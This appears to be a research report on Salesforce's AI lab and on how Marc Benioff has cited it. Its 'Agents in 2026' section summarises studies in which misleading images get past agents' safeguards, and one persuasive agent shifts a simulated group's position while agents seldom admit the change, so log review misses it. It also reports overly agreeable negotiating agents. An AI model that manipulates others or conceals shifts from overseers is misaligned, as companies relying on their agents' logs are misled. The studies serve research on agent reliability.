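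SIMPLE measures how many easy questions a model gets right, which is not quite the same as consistency. A model that gets the same 80% right on every run would score the same as one that gets a different 80% right each time. Laban and Hayashi's U measures that difference, and they say a reliable model should have a U below 15 in multi-turn conversation. Salesforce also presents eVerse, the lab's simulation system, as a way to measure and train agents for both capability and consistency.

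So both halves of EGI are measurable, and Savarese could make it a concrete target by specifying the tasks, the number of repeat runs and the scores that count as success. Salesforce doesn't appear to have done so. In the article on CRMArena, Savarese tells readers that their EGI is "probably ahead of the game" if they use Data Cloud and other Salesforce products, as if customers could already buy it. Salesforce also advertises its NeurIPS papers as work on enterprise general intelligence, but none of the nine summaries uses the term or includes a score for it.

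### Agents in 2026

A popular way to try to make agents more dependable is to have several divide the work and check each other. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested six systems that design such teams automatically against a deliberately simple baseline, in which a single model answers the same question five times and the most common answer is chosen.

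The teams cost up to ten times as much and did not consistently do better. The clear exception was very hard mathematics, where they helped GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers examined the systems to see why. In one, GPT-5 agents agreed immediately in more than 90% of cases, so they had nothing to discuss. In another, half of the final designs only asked the same question three times and combined the answers.

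The usual tests may not suit teams of agents, so the researchers wrote one that should. Each problem gives the system a month of share prices and several investors' trades, and it has to work out who reached a profit or loss target first or last, so different agents can handle different investors. GPT-5 with simple voting scored 57.0%, and the best automatically designed team scored six points higher at nearly twice the cost. A team the researchers designed by hand scored 96.5% for about the same cost as voting. Much of that gain probably came from their knowledge of the problem, because they had broken it into steps themselves and left the final comparison to ordinary code.

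Two of the six systems came from the lab itself, so its researchers had no obvious interest in publishing these results. The paper is on the NeurIPS programme under a narrower title that specifies "automatically orchestrated" teams. The lab is still pursuing the idea, and another of its NeurIPS papers reports accuracy gains of up to 8% from a better way of training the model that directs the team.

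Agents can also waste a lot of money even when they finish a job. In *The AI Bill You're Not Watching*, published on 1 December, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI on typical AI research tasks, using a simulated cluster of graphics processors. The agents often used more than twice the processor time a careful engineer needed. In a typical run, the model's own text cost less than $2 and the wasted processor time about $90. The lab built detailed planning instructions and fixed scheduling software that together removed roughly 90% of the waste for Anthropic's Claude models. The code is public, so others can check the results.

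Three days later, in *When Agents Meet*, Venkit, Wu and colleagues (2026) described how agents with opposing interests deal with each other. In one study, buying and selling agents negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, warranty and delivery date. Agents given information about the other side's priorities could identify what mattered to it more than 70% of the time, but they used this badly. Sellers conceded the buyer's preferred model and colour while the final price moved by less than $1,000. Sellers who knew the buyer's priorities got worse results, and the share of failed deals rose from 13% to 22%. Venkit and colleagues think the models are too agreeable, which is plausible because developers train them to help whoever is talking to them.

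Pictures made buying agents easier to persuade. Across 450 scenarios and six models, adding product photos or social media posts made sales pitches about 17% more effective than text alone. Misleading images also got past safeguards that worked on text. In a third study, of simulated social networks with 18 to 42 members, a single persuasive agent could shift the whole group's position. Agents acknowledged changing their position in fewer than 0.2% of messages, so a company that reads only its agents' chat logs would probably miss the shift.

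Salesforce has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells businesses both agents and the controls meant to make them behave as intended. Venkit and colleagues published their summary on 4 December, and outsiders have not yet had time to repeat the experiments.

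## How Benioff has cited the lab

Marc Benioff talks about AI in most of his interviews and investor calls, but mostly about Salesforce's AI in general, and he seldom seems to mention the lab. He doesn't appear to name the lab, Socher or Savarese in the earnings calls of February, May and August 2026, and press accounts of his remarks in 2017 and 2023 don't show him doing so either. He speaks in public so often that he has probably named them somewhere.

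### Einstein, 2016 to 2018

Benioff's best-documented remarks from the lab's first years are about the Einstein brand. He told Lashinsky (2017), in *Friendly AI Is Aim Of Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff*, that the owner of einstein.com had offered, unprompted, to sell him the address. His product marketers wanted a functional name, such as Salesforce Intelligence, and their first design was a cloud with a neutron circling it. Benioff overruled them because he wanted "an Einstein that I can love", and the company ended up with a cartoon of the physicist.

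The story is about marketing and doesn't mention Socher, MetaMind or the research behind the product. It appeared in a short newsletter item drawn from an interview for a longer feature, so Benioff may have talked about the science too. He had good reason to praise Socher, whose startup he had backed before Salesforce bought it, but there are few direct quotations from him about Socher or MetaMind from these years.

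On two earnings calls in 2026, he also recalled consulting Einstein about his own business. On 25 February, he reminded investors that he used to tell them about this and said that Einstein had run on Salesforce's own models (Salesforce, 2026, call transcript). On 26 August, he recalled asking Einstein in staff meetings how the sales forecast would turn out, and said that in many cases "it knew more than our folks" because it could see all the company's records (Salesforce, 2026, call transcript).

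Benioff was recalling these events almost a decade later, and he gave no figures for how often Einstein's forecasts beat his managers'. His account is probably weak evidence about the lab. Socher's group was publishing on translation and summarising, which are different problems from forecasting sales from CRM records, and Salesforce had bought other machine learning companies whose staff could have built the forecasts.

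### Research as a selling point in 2023

After ChatGPT appeared, Benioff had to persuade investors that Salesforce was ready for generative AI. On the call of 31 May 2023, he predicted that it would be more revolutionary than any earlier technology "in our lifetime, or maybe any lifetime" (Robison, 2023, *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff talks up A.I. ambitions*). The anecdote he told on the call was about another company's AI. He had gone to dinner at the house of his neighbour Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who demonstrated some advanced technology on his laptop. Benioff noticed that the only application Altman was using was Slack, the messaging service that Salesforce owns.

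On the next call, on 30 August, Benioff did refer to the company's expertise in AI research and prompt engineering, according to Keenan (2023) in *Salesforce AI Strategy Banks on Prompt Engineering in Q2 Earnings*. This is the closest he came that year to claiming a research achievement, but Keenan only paraphrases him, so it is unclear whether he named the lab. Keenan, an industry analyst, was promoting his own prompt-based approach to business AI and wrote that he was "thrilled" by the emphasis on prompts, so he may have given the remark more weight than Benioff did.

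### Did the lab pioneer prompt engineering?

Salesforce made Clara Shih its first head of AI in March 2023. In an interview that Salesforce (2023) published on 18 May, she said that the research team had "pioneered prompt engineering in 2018", a much stronger claim than having expertise in it. The quoted words link to *The Natural Language Decathlon*, usually called decaNLP, a paper by McCann and others in Socher's group.

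In 2018 researchers usually built a separate model for each language task. McCann and colleagues trained one model on ten tasks by turning every training example into a question, a context and an answer. For translation, the question was how to say a sentence in German, the context was the English sentence and the answer was the German one. For sentiment, the question was whether a sentence was positive or negative. Other tasks included summarising news articles, turning requests into database queries and identifying whom a pronoun refers to. The network had no separate part for each task, so it had to use the question to determine which task to perform.

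The model wrote its answers one word at a time, taking each word from a general vocabulary, the context or the question. Because it could copy labels such as "positive" and "negative" from the question, a user could replace them with other words and the model might still pick the right one. McCann and colleagues reported some success at sorting text in ways that the training hadn't covered.

This closely resembles how people now use chatbots, giving one model requests in ordinary language. It also influenced the models that made prompting common. OpenAI's February 2019 paper on GPT-2 cites decaNLP as a demonstration that a single model can infer its task from the text it is given.

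In an interview with VentureBeat in about early 2024, Shih also said that the lab's researchers had kept working on language models for years while reputable journals rejected their papers, including one on prompt engineering. She probably meant decaNLP. Reviewers reject papers for many reasons, so a rejection would be consistent with the lab being ahead of its time but would not prove it. Shih's account of this period is also second-hand, since she said in the same interview that she had first heard of large language models in November 2021, three years after the decaNLP paper.

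The main argument against the claim is that the model had been trained on all ten tasks, with large numbers of worked examples for most of them. For translation and summarising, the question was the same every time, so nobody had to find a good wording. Prompt engineering usually means taking a general model, such as OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020, which learned mainly by predicting text from the internet, and trying different wordings or adding a few examples until it does a job nobody specifically trained it for. The decaNLP model would have failed if asked for a French translation, because its translation training covered only German.

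The idea of treating language tasks as questions was also older than 2018. Socher's team at MetaMind argued in 2015 that most language tasks could be handled that way. Salesforce hadn't yet bought MetaMind, so this strengthens Socher's claim to the idea but weakens Salesforce's.

DecaNLP is closer to instruction tuning than to prompt engineering. In instruction tuning, which became standard practice a few years later, developers train a model on many tasks written as requests so that it learns to follow new ones. Salesforce can fairly say that its lab was early in giving one model many tasks in plain language, but the claim that it "pioneered prompt engineering" overstates what the paper did.

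Shih gives a more convincing account of how the lab's work reached customers. In November 2021, Salesforce met with the fashion company Gucci, which wanted help for its customer service staff but didn't believe in chatbots. Savarese demonstrated CodeGen, a few months before its public release. Gucci became the first pilot customer for Einstein GPT, which Salesforce announced in March 2023 and which combined its own models with OpenAI's. When people asked how the company had built the product in three months, Shih answered that it had taken 15. Benioff could have used this story to promote the lab, but it is Shih who credits the lab in it.

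### The "trust revolution" and AGI

At Dreamforce in September 2023, Benioff said that generative AI needed a "trust revolution", according to ITPro's *Dreamforce 2023*. He complained that the industry talks of hallucinations when a model presents false information as fact, and said, "I call them lies." He also accused the companies behind the models of training them on data they had "mostly stolen" or taken from the internet, and warned that they wanted corporate data next.

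Benioff mostly cited how Salesforce is run as evidence that it was different. The company had appointed a chief trust officer and let customers control access to their own data. It was also promoting the Einstein Trust Layer, which is meant to stop outside model providers from keeping customers' data.

In ITPro's account, Benioff cites none of the lab's findings. The article's statistics come from Salesforce's research on workers' opinions, including its finding that 73% thought generative AI brought new security risks. Benioff credited "my engineering teams" with the company's plan to do things differently. He could have used some of the lab's work, such as the CTRL team's warning that its method couldn't show whether a statement was true. But the lab's most relevant study, CRMArena-Pro, which tested confidentiality, did not appear until two years later.

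The lab's record would also have weakened his criticism of other companies' training data. Its researchers had trained CodeGen on a public text collection and on code other people had put online. Benioff had complained about companies collecting public data as well as stealing data, though the two are not the same.

Less is on record about Benioff's views on AGI. In August 2025, he said on the podcast *20VC* that he was very suspicious of anyone who used the term and that people had been oversold on what AI was about to do. There is no clear evidence that he based this view on the lab's research. Its work on models that solve hard problems but fail easy ones, which Savarese had used to argue for Enterprise General Intelligence, would have given him a better argument than suspicion alone. AGI doesn't seem to have come up in Benioff's remarks on the 2026 earnings calls.

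### Claudeforce and the earnings calls of 2025 and 2026

By 2025 Benioff was talking mainly about agents. In his prepared remarks on 3 September, transcribed by Salesforce, he said that the company probably had the most accurate agents in the industry. He credited this to Data Cloud, which combines a customer's data from different systems, and cited no benchmark. CRMArena-Pro, published a few months earlier, didn't test Agentforce, so its results couldn't be evidence for his claim.

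Investors were starting to worry that language models would replace business software. On the December call Benioff dismissed this as a "false narrative", according to CRN Asia's *Salesforce Q3 earnings*. He answered more fully on a call in February 2026, when he showed a diagram of Salesforce's products with the language models at the bottom. He listed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others and joked, "We love all of our children equally." Later in the call he said of the available models, "We make some of them ourself", and added that Salesforce had always had models in its infrastructure, including the ones behind Einstein.

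On that call, he thanked the engineering team and credited Patrick Stokes, then the chief marketing officer, with inventing the "agentic work unit", a count of the tasks that agents complete. On the May call, transcribed by Salesforce (2026), he said the company had kept its engineering staff at about 15,000 for two years because AI had made its engineers more efficient. He said it was spending a lot with OpenAI and also used Anthropic's models and coding tools. He didn't mention the lab's researchers in any of these remarks.

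Benioff announced Claudeforce live on CNBC on 26 August with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The product puts Anthropic's model Claude and its Cowork interface on top of a customer's Salesforce system. For example, a sales manager can ask which deals are at risk, and Claude finds the answer in the company's records or builds a small application to display it. Customers must buy one of Salesforce's premium editions to get it. Benioff called it a combination of "the number one AI in the world" and the number one CRM.

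This was a sales pitch, and he had financial reasons to make it. Anthropic is a Salesforce customer, a supplier and now a partner, and in February he had said Salesforce owned almost 1% of it. The pitch also differed sharply from his attack on model companies in 2023. He answered the old worry about corporate data by saying that Salesforce had spent three years developing "zero data retention". He said this meant that no data goes to any model, which can't be literally true if Claude is to answer questions about that data. The term usually means that the model's provider doesn't keep the data afterwards.

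The lab's work came up on the August call only after an analyst asked about the choice between open models and the leading commercial ones. Benioff thought customers cared about this as little as they care which chip or router they use, then added that Salesforce "also makes a lot of models too, by the way". He said the company had been writing them since about 2015 and that anyone could find them all on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

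The lab's open releases support the general point of this claim about research output, but its details are imprecise. Salesforce didn't have the lab in 2015, so he may have been counting MetaMind's work before the purchase or models from another part of the company. "All" was also too strong within weeks, if not already, because Salesforce announced Koa in September and kept its weights private.

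### Has the lab become less important to him?

The 2026 calls could suggest that the lab has become less important to Benioff's case for Salesforce. In 2023 he cited the company's research to investors as a reason for confidence, but three years later he mentioned its models only in passing while praising Anthropic's. His comparison of models with chips and routers also implies that Salesforce could leave making them to others.

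But there is little evidence that Benioff used to say much more about the lab. This report has only an analyst's paraphrase of his August 2023 remark about research, and his 2017 account of Einstein was about its name. The use of outside models wasn't new either, since Shih was already telling customers in May 2023 that they could choose a supported model from another company, bring their own or use one of Salesforce's. Earnings calls also reveal little about a chief executive's view of basic research, because investors mainly want to hear about sales. On 2 December 2026, according to Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026), his message was that customers were adopting and using the company's AI products faster.

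The other possibility is that the lab's work has moved to the systems around other companies' models. Benioff argues that this is where Salesforce earns its money. In August he told investors that a language model can answer the same question differently each time, that Salesforce's data, applications and permissions behave predictably, and that customers need both. Much of the lab's recent work fits this distinction. Its researchers test other companies' models on CRM tasks, train agents in simulated businesses and write software that stops Claude from wasting computing time. Even Koa started as an Nvidia model. On the August call, three weeks before Koa's launch, Benioff told investors it was exciting that companies could fine-tune Nvidia's models.

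This explains the lab's research better than the idea that it has fallen out of favour. But it doesn't explain why Benioff doesn't mention the lab, since he could easily credit it for work on the systems he is selling. When he lists what makes those systems valuable, he talks about products and acquisitions such as MuleSoft and Informatica, which connect and manage data. He may value the lab and see no reason to mention it to investors, or he may think of it as one engineering team among many. The lab's budget over time would be better evidence than his speeches, but Salesforce doesn't publish it.
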